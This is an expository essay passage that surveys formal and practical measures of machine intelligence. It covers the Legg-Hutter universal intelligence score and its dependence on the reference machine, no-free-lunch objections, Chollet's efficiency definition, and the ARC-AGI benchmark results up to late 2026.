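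We can compute a lower bound on an agent's score. If the agent earns 0.6 in an environment and we have a 10-bit program for that environment, the environment adds at least 0.6 × 2⁻¹⁰ to the score, because a shorter program would only increase the environment's weight. Testing more environments raises this bound, but we can't tell how far it is from the full score.

This makes it hard to be sure of a ranking. In the earlier example, the generalist beat the specialist by 0.197 to 0.089 over environments A, B and C, whose weights add up to 0.328. If these were only the first three environments we had tested, the rest could have a combined weight of up to 0.672, and the specialist might do much better in them. A lead is conclusive only if it is larger than the combined weight the untested environments could have.

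The human score is even harder to estimate. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments, or on every environment in turn, starting with those that have the shortest programs. Testing in order requires resetting the agent each time, because it could otherwise learn which environment comes next. Unlike a program, a person can't be restored to an earlier state. Without a human score, we can't say which scores are well beyond the human level.

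Legg and Hutter wondered whether some theorem might limit how well computable agents can score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that computable agents can come as close as we like to the highest possible score, which belongs to the incomputable agent AIXI. For example, an agent can store AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table. Their version of the score discounts later rewards, so what happens after a large enough k hardly matters. The proof shows that such a table exists but doesn't provide a practical way to fill it in.

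### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. In the earlier example, A, B and C had complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Suppose they have complexities of 5, 1 and 6 bits on another machine. As before, the generalist earns 0.6 everywhere, and the specialist earns 1.0 in B and 0.1 elsewhere.

| Environment | New weight | Generalist, weighted | Specialist, weighted |
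|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 bits) | 0.0313 | 0.0188 | 0.0031 |
| B (1 bit) | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.5000 |
| C (6 bits) | 0.0156 | 0.0094 | 0.0016 |
| **Score** | | **0.328** | **0.505** |

The specialist now wins, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter expect an environment's complexity to differ by only a small number of bits between two reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 1,000-bit difference, which hardly matters for a very long string, can change the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

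Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine can give AIXI a score near zero. Suppose AIXI, built for an ordinary reference machine, begins by pressing the left button. In some environment, an agent that presses left first never receives any reward, while an agent that presses anything else first receives the full reward forever. Leike and Hutter construct a new machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the usual way. On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999. The new machine can still run every program, so Legg and Hutter's definition allows it.

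We could try to avoid this by building AIXI for the new machine, since AIXI always has the highest score on the machine it was built for. But then AIXI can behave very stupidly by ordinary standards. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but cuts off all reward forever if it doesn't. Leike and Hutter call starting weights that strongly favour such an environment a dogmatic prior.

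Suppose AIXI starts with 99% of its weight on this environment and 1% on the usual mixture of all environments. While it does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative weights don't change. If it breaks the rule, it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward. As long as it expects to earn more than that by doing nothing, it will keep doing nothing and never find out that the threat was empty.

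So any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score very close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter also showed that every agent can get the same score if lifetimes are limited to m cycles. They choose a machine that scrambles an agent's first m actions in every possible way, all weighted equally. Pressing left then has the same average effect as pressing right, so the agent's actions don't change its score.

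A bad choice of universal machine causes Solomonoff's predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it receives the correct answer each time, whatever it predicted. AIXI receives only the results of the actions it takes, so an early bias can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so dominance can't be used to rank agents without weighting the environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads them to the point where they first differ and then rewards only the first agent's choice, and another that rewards only the second agent's. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, even one that acts at random, so this property doesn't set AIXI apart.

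The obvious reply is that these machines are contrived and we should use a simple one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols a reference machine can have. They expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and note that natural choices of machine don't much affect how their simple example agents rank.

We might try to exclude rigged machines by requiring that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other using a short program, but a rigged machine can be simple enough to pass. Leike and Hutter calculated that if a rigged machine makes AIXI obey a rule whenever AIXI expects doing so to earn more than 1/1,000 of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the reverse, the program has to describe the ordinary machine, the rule and the threshold,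 so it can be short if the rule is "do nothing". The requirement also assumes that we already know which machine is the ordinary one.

Markus Müller tried to avoid that assumption by weighting machines according to how easily other machines can imitate them. Each machine's weight depends on the weights of the others, so the method requires a self-consistent set of weights, and Müller proved that no such set exists.

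Requiring symmetry may work better. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity produce matching symmetries in Legg-Hutter scores. Suppose a machine gives every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. Then a heavily weighted environment that rewards doing nothing can't by itself raise the score of "do nothing", because its mirror image punishes doing nothing and has equal weight. But many machines could satisfy this condition, and the choice among them might still change how the generalist and the specialist rank.

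*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. Presumably this would make things familiar to people count as simple, since the model learned from human text. We would then have to choose a language model, and the scores might change with each new release.

We could also give more weight to tasks that interest humans. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better on these tasks than AIXI. For example, you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving software in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues note that choosing a different reference machine is a mild way of favouring relevant environments. They suggest that the practical remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources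 and train a general predictor on it.

Favouring environments that matter to humans excludes absurd cases, such as one that punishes pressing the left button, but it doesn't determine a ranking. If A, B and C were medicine, law and engineering, reasonable people would still weight them differently. The score therefore fails the test of independence from arbitrary choices. This is the most damaging objection, because changing the reference machine can reverse almost any ranking.

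### No free lunch

Some critics argue that the "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. The best known of these theorems concerns search algorithms, which look for good values of an unknown function by trying one point after another. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible function has the same weight.

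Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. You can open two boxes and want to find at least one prize. You might open box 1 and then box 2, or let your second choice depend on what you find in the first. Every strategy succeeds in six of the eight arrangements, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

Now suppose that prizes and empty boxes always alternate, so that only two arrangements are possible. If you open box 1 and find it empty, you should open box 2, which must contain a prize. Someone who follows this rule always succeeds, whereas someone who opens box 3 instead succeeds only half the time. The first method is now better, but only because we changed which arrangements are possible.

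Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses the general point with a formula:

P(result) = Σ P(f) × D(f), over all functions f

where P(f) is the probability of facing the function f, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm gets that result on f. An algorithm does well if it suits the functions that it is likely to face.

Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give every environment the same weight. But Wolpert warns that unequal weights don't by themselves justify preferring one algorithm to another. A further theorem shows that all algorithms also perform equally when averaged over every possible set of weights, so an algorithm that beats another on some sets does correspondingly worse on the rest. To justify preferring one algorithm, we need a reason to accept particular weights.

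The Legg-Hutter score, like Wolpert's formula, multiplies results by weights and adds them up. If agents had a fixed number of cycles and every possible environment had the same weight, an agent acting at random would score as well as any other. So the measure distinguishes intelligent agents from unintelligent ones only because it gives environments different weights.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their work a conscientious effort but rejects this justification. Wolpert also discusses Tor Lattimore and Hutter's attempt to use program length to refute the no free lunch theorems. In Wolpert's view, they simply assume that shorter programs are more likely, which the theorems allow.

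In the measure's defence, every method of learning from experience needs some such assumption. Scientists prefer theories that have predicted new data well. The no free lunch theorems support this preference no more than they support choosing whichever theory has predicted worst, yet, as Wolpert notes, nobody disputes the preference. It seems reasonable for a measure of intelligence to assume that the world has regularities, since ours evidently does. But Legg and Hutter's measure assumes much more, because it gives every environment an exact weight that depends on the reference machine, and the success of science doesn't determine which machine to use.

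### Rewards

The Legg-Hutter score represents every goal by rewards that come from the environment and add up to at most 1. Human goals don't obviously work like this. If you touch something hot, the pain comes from your own body's interpretation of what happened, rather than from a reward supplied by the environment.

Legg and Hutter accept that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent. They don't give the agent complete control over its rewards, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. For simplicity, they include the goal system in the environment. This seems acceptable for measuring how well an agent pursues the goals it has, though it doesn't measure how well the agent would choose its own.

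In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) raises the deeper problem that ordinary numbers can't accurately represent every goal. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, you eventually pass any number. Suppose there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and a masterpiece significantly more beautiful than all of them. If each significant improvement adds at least 0.01 to the reward, the songs' rewards will eventually pass any reward we give the masterpiece. We could keep the songs in the right order with rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and 1 for the masterpiece, but the later improvements would then look negligible even though each was significant.

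For readers who doubt that beauty works this way, Alexander gives an example from mathematics. It starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic and repeatedly adds an axiom stating that the previous theory is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the one before, and a further theory can prove that all of them together are consistent. No ordinary numbers could accurately reward an agent for writing the strongest theory it can. Alexander admits that the task is contrived, but argues that an artificial general intelligence should at least be able to understand and attempt it.

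Replacing infinite rewards with very large numbers doesn't always work either. Alexander imagines a red button that always gives a reward of 1 and a blue button that gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the others. The next infinite reward is always worth the wait. But if we replace the infinite reward with a million, then after the 1,048,576th press the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to get the next million. It would then get more reward from the red button, which is the wrong choice in the original problem.

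Alexander suggests two solutions. We could tell the agent which outcomes are preferable without giving it any numbers, or we could use a number system that includes infinite quantities, such as the surreal numbers. But without numbers, we couldn't add up an agent's results to get a score. Alexander thinks the surreal numbers are the most promising system but hesitates to call them practical.

Finite rewards and penalties are probably adequate for most goals. Alexander cites research on cancer treatment in which a patient's death "should be avoided at any cost", a requirement no finite penalty can express. But patients accept small risks of death for operations that only relieve pain, which suggests they don't treat death as infinitely bad.

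The argument is more troubling when Alexander applies it to intelligence. There might be an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another machine significantly more intelligent than all of them. In that case, no measure that uses ordinary numbers could be accurate. Since every Legg-Hutter score lies between 0 and 1, the gaps between the scores of successive machines would have to shrink towards zero. A score that can't show large differences between very intelligent systems is poorly suited to defining superintelligence.

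### Resources

Legg and Hutter's framework sets no limit on how long an agent can compute before each action, because the environment does not change until the agent acts. A program that took a century to choose each chess move would get the same score as one that chose the same moves in a second.

Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limited resources in the definition of intelligence. If every real agent unavoidably has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. Legg and Hutter still regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research, and they point out that their measure does reward agents for learning quickly from limited data.

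Limits on resources matter if the world has deadlines. All real drivers think at a limited speed, but one who needs a minute to notice a red light is a bad driver. The Legg-Hutter score can't reflect how long an agent takes to choose an action, because the environment receives only the action itself.

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a variant of the Legg-Hutter measure that divides an agent's performance on each goal by the computation it used. His version also lets us choose how likely each environment and goal is, so it can describe intelligence in a particular kind of world.

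Dividing by effort can favour very simple programs. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 using 900 units of computing, another earns 0.6 using 100 units, and a trivial program earns 0.1 using one unit. Their adjusted scores are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.1, so the trivial program ranks first. This ranking may be sensible for choosing which program to run on a cheap phone, but a superintelligence that needed a whole data centre would still be a superintelligence. Goertzel's variant is therefore better as a measure of efficiency than as a replacement for the Legg-Hutter score.

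It may be better to test a program together with its hardware. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from the Legg-Hutter score but replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks:

I = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

where each w is a weight for difficulty and each P is the system's performance on a task, from 0 to 1. The result depends on both the algorithm and the hardware that runs it. If we added deadlines to the tasks, slow systems would lose points without small programs gaining any merely for being small. But someone would have to choose the tasks, the weights and the deadlines.

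### Agents that are part of the world

Every environment in the Legg-Hutter measure is computable, but AIXI isn't, so none of the environments can contain AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore can't treat itself as part of the world or consider that the world might contain another AIXI. If two AIXIs played a game against each other, each would face an opponent that can't exist in any environment it considers.

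Agents that try to predict each other face a related difficulty. If your choice depends on what you expect me to do, I have to predict your prediction of me, which depends on my prediction of you, and so on without end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this by replacing environments with universes, which include the agent as well as its surroundings, so the agent has to predict its own actions and observations. The paper shows that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth.

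This condition is hard to meet because the agent's hypotheses must include a universe that contains the agent itself. The paper uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An ordinary device that did this would contradict itself, as H did when program D did the opposite of what H answered. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases.

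Being part of the world can change how an agent should behave. Suppose an agent and an identical copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting gets more points whatever the copy does. Its copy does the same, so both get 1. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects the two to match, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

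The paper argues that this kind of reasoning follows from Occam's razor. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two different agents, because the descriptions of similar agents can share much of their code. Universes with similar agents therefore start with more weight. More orthodox theories of rational choice still recommend defecting, since cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

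These results improve the theory of the ideal agent more than the measure itself. The Legg-Hutter score already covers worlds that contain other computable agents, so it can test how a real system deals with people or other programs. The new theory also gives more weight to simpler universes, so it still needs a reference machine to measure simplicity.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to treating software as intelligent by itself. Descartes believed that the mind and body were separate substances. Bennett thinks AI researchers make a similar mistake about software and hardware, and calls it "computational dualism". If f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour and f₃ is the world, then performance is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The software does nothing without an interpreter, so any claim about its intelligence depends on the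 interpreter. Bennett's main example is Leike and Hutter's results.

Legg and Hutter's framework lets us count the software and its hardware together as the agent, which easily answers part of this objection. But that doesn't help us choose the reference machine, which is separate from the computer that runs the agent and determines how much weight each environment gets.

Bennett's alternative uses the weakness of policies instead of the length of programs. It defines a task by its possible inputs and correct outputs, and a policy as a constraint on outputs. A learner should choose the weakest policy that fits the examples it has seen, the one that rules out the least. Suppose the learner knows that, among the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly the even ones are correct. "Even" and "even and less than 1,000" both fit, but "even" is weaker because it allows more numbers. Rewriting a policy in a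 longer form doesn't change its weakness, because weakness depends on what the policy permits.

Bennett relies on earlier proofs that choosing the weakest policy is the most efficient way to learn from examples if all tasks are equally likely. From this, Bennett derives an upper limit on intelligence and concludes that AGI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed. Reaching the limit can require an unlimited vocabulary of facts about the world. Real systems have finite vocabularies, so Bennett accepts that none will reach it in practice.

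The alternative also involves arbitrary choices. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely because anything else would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But the number of possible tasks depends on how finely we divide the world into states. If we distinguish a hundred kinds of rain instead of describing the weather as either wet or dry, tasks that involve the weather make up a larger share of the total, so a policy for dealing with weather is more likely to be useful. Bennett doesn't have to choose a reference machine but must choose how to describe the world, and that choice can also change which policy ranks highest.

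## Measures that can be tested on real systems

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score, but researchers have built some tests that approximate it and others that start from a different idea of intelligence. These tests run on real systems, so we can check whether the results make sense.

### Tests built on program length

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. A typical item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … The next letter is g, because the item alternates between two series, one moving backwards one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards two at a time (a, c, e, g).

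Test makers usually measure a question's difficulty by how many people get it right. The C-test instead bases difficulty on the length of the shortest program that prints the series. To make this computable, it adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. A program that runs for too long then can't have the lowest total, so the search for the lowest total always ends.

The search is still slow. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that working out the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. It also describes the C-test as incomplete, because a letter series doesn't respond to anything test-takers do, so they have nothing to explore.

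Series questions can also be easy for a program that isn't intelligent. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several published IQ tests. It recognised common types of question and applied simple rules to them, and it could do nothing else. People who are good at series questions are usually good at other mental tasks too, but a program written to answer series questions may not be.

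Legg and Veness's own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is interactive. It approximates the Legg-Hutter score by writing environments at random, bit by bit. Simple environments then appear more often, in line with the Legg-Hutter weights, and nobody has to calculate those weights. The estimate is just an average:

AIQ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

where V₁ is the agent's reward in the first environment sampled, and so on.

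The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth for random events. Each program reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward and an observation. For example, the program ",.." reads an action and outputs it as both the reward and the observation, so the agent only has to find out which action earns the highest reward. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, since it might never stop, but about 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

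Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 environments. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, from worst to best:

1. an agent that acts at random;
2. an agent that records the average reward for each action but ignores its observations;
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation;
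4. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

We would expect this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving it more time to plan raised its score.

The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered the reference machine by varying the number of symbols on the tape or swapping the order of rewards and observations. They found it encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results, but acknowledged that it was only one machine. A machine whose language was designed for handling lists, or based on logic, would favour agents that are good at that kind of task.

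AIQ can compare programs, but getting a human score would be very hard. Ten thousand trials of 100,000 cycles make a billion actions, which would take a person about 32 years at one action per second. The person might still do badly, since Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments whose programs were around 30 symbols long.

Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people in 2011 using much smaller environments, each with three, six or nine randomly connected states and rewards that moved along a fixed random path. People did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this is because random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, it would be a mistake to use the human score on such a test as the baseline, because a slightly better version of Q-learning would count as superhuman. Removing everything that favours humans makes a test more neutral,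 but the test can then miss most of what we mean by intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that we should test machines on the kinds of tasks that humans can learn, rather than measure them on a single absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well, so we could extract a general fitness factor from their results, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. A measure of intelligence therefore has to specify a scope, meaning a set of tasks and how much each one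 matters. Chollet accepts that the choice of scope is subjective.

Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can give a system almost any amount of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data, without making it any better at learning something new. So he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In symbols, with slightly simpler notation than Chollet's, a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope of

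v × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)

where θ is the level of skill required, v is the value we place on reaching it, and the sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level. The probability of each course is p(C), so a system that only sometimes succeeds loses points.

The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

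- **Priors (P)** are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A fast learner isn't charged for repetition after it has learned the task, but a slow learner that still needs the repetition is.
- **Generalisation difficulty (G)** is the share that we would still have to work out if we had the initial system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.

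Chollet illustrates the last of these with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if the test includes a true point at −0.1. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly, so the simplest rule that fits the training data may leave out information that is needed later.

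Suppose v and θ are both 1, and three systems become equally good at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first two each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 300 bits of experience and the second needs 800. The third starts with the whole solution built in.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Preprogrammed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
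| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Score, G / (P + E)** | **0.8** | **0.4** | **0** |

The quick learner scores twice as high as the slow one, although their skills are equal. The preprogrammed system scores zero because it had nothing to learn. A score of zero seems right for a program like the one Sanghi and Dowe wrote.

Measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns seems wrong for a superintelligence. A system that already surpassed every human at every known task would have nothing left to learn about those tasks, so it would score zero on all of them. If we included tasks that nobody has invented yet, the score would depend on how quickly the system learned those, but most people would call it superintelligent because of what it could already do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, makes a similar point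 more generally. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept amounts to nothing more.

Chollet allows for intelligence beyond the human level. A system could learn human tasks more efficiently than we do, or learn a wider range of tasks. But he holds that a fair comparison requires a level of skill that both systems can reach, and that comparing their maximum skill doesn't compare their intelligence. His approach would leave out the case where a machine reaches a level of skill no human can.

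The formula also shares some problems with the Legg-Hutter score, because it relies on shortest programs. Chollet presents it mainly as a guide for designing practical tests, not as the one true definition. Since prior knowledge is hard to measure, Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors.

### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet's own test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and a new grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to the new grid. The tasks avoid words and cultural symbols. They assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, the understanding of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that infants are thought to have from birth or soon after.

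People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study of 316 people on the 400 public evaluation tasks, in which the average score was 64.2%. Morris and colleagues used that average to measure jaggedness.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, language models improved rapidly at most other things but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. This supports Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, since the models gained a lot of knowledge without getting much better at unfamiliar puzzles.

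In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on 100 private tasks for $2,680, or about $27 per task. A second run scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which at the same rate would cost about $4,600 per task. Chollet's formula does not account for this difference, because it counts the information a system uses rather than the computing. ARC Prize therefore reports cost alongside each score.

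ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its tasks combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize reported at the time that, among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54% at $30. A year later the test was nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December, scored 91.25%, and all the winning programs can run offline (Faisal 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*).

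It is unclear how much of this improvement was in learning efficiency. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet in its reasoning it correctly used ARC's colours, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. The model had far more relevant experience than the test was designed for. A high score then shows skill, but we can't turn it into a measure of intelligence using Chollet's formula without knowing P and E.

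High scores on the puzzles also don't guarantee ability at other tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on the first version and 89.2% on the second, but it did worse than human professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures experience more directly. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs. Trying things at random uses up actions, so a player who quickly works out the rules does better.

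The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, usually for less than ten minutes, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them completed every level. So although *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, a typical person might fail many of them.

The score for a level is (h / a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

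The best models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out, even though they already did well on its earlier versions. Their success on puzzles with worked examples had not carried over to games they had to explore. The scores then rose quickly.

| Release or test date, 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
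| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even on the setting with no extended reasoning. The 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a different test setup, so the table makes the rise between the two models look steeper than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and compressing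 histories had already tripled GPT-5.6's score.

The right score depends on what counts as part of the system. Chollet told The Decoder that general settings available to every customer are acceptable but that software made for the benchmark isn't. This seems reasonable. People remember their own reasoning between moves, so a model that can do the same is closer to the human test-takers. By contrast, the designers of one harness supplied much of the intelligence themselves by including human-written strategies. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

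Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers far less, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed. But Astra used its experience more efficiently. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On these games, AI has passed the human level in the way Chollet's definition requires, if we set aside how much it knew at the start.

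The official scores can't show how far a system exceeds the human level. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that needs 10 gets the same score as one that needs 2, because the foundation caps the credit for beating the baseline. The cap stops a single lucky shortcut from distorting the results, and anyone interested in superhuman performance can look at the number of actions instead.

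Even without the cap, scores would have a limit. If a level takes at least eight actions even for someone who already knows the rules, and the human baseline is 20 actions, no system can be more than two and a half times as efficient as the baseline, however intelligent it is. The baseline is also fairly low for a definition of superintelligence, since it represents ordinary people playing for the first time rather than the best players.

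The games also can't reveal an ability that humans lack, because the foundation rejected any game that people couldn't finish. A test could use human priors and still reveal such an ability. Chollet notes that people handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. A game in four dimensions would still use basic geometry, and a machine that learned it easily would have an ability we lack. But nobody could say how many actions a human would need, so we would know that the machine was better without knowing by how much. Someone would also have to decide whether four-dimensional games matter, and Chollet's formula gives no weight to tasks outside human interests.

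ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation is considering future tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. It says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, and it designs a new version as the old one gets too easy. Passing any one version may therefore be necessary for superintelligence, but it isn't sufficient.

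### Generalising from a short description

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a much simpler formula:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in some domain, and C is the length in bits of its complete description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

A logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about four bits to describe, so its density is 1/4. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, for a density of about 0.01. Ned Block's imaginary lookup-table machine, which stores one reply for every possible conversation of 100 words, scores far worse, with a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

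Choi cares most about how the density changes as the domain grows. A multiplication table gets longer as we add larger numbers, so its density falls towards zero. Choi calls this memorising. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density rises without limit. Choi calls this knowing. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length falls in between. Its density stays about the same because longer numbers require more parts.

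This captures an important difference and explains why many people don't regard Block's machine as intelligent, but it doesn't give a useful ranking of intelligent systems. Suppose a multiplication program is 1,000 bits long. For numbers of up to 1,000 digits, log₂ N is roughly 6,600, which gives a density of 6.6. A language model with a trillion eight-bit parameters that multiplied equally well would have a density of less than a billionth, because everything else it can do makes its description longer. The two systems are equal if we look only at whether the density keeps growing, since both can multiply.

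Choi accepts that the density is always relative to a domain, so we would have to combine domains to define superintelligence. But a system that knew every domain humans know might still be no better than us in any of them. The definition also applies only to domains with clear standards of correctness, so it is easier to use for arithmetic than for negotiation or research.

### Beating groups of experts

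*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* defines a superintelligence level that is closer to what most people mean by the word. A system must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks. People could test this, unlike a comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. But with enough tasks, even a tiny lead meets the paper's requirement.

The definition also allows testers to use the best existing automated systems, rather than human experts, as the baseline. The threshold would then rise whenever someone built a better system. Genewein and colleagues' cutoff of 2010 is meant to avoid this problem.

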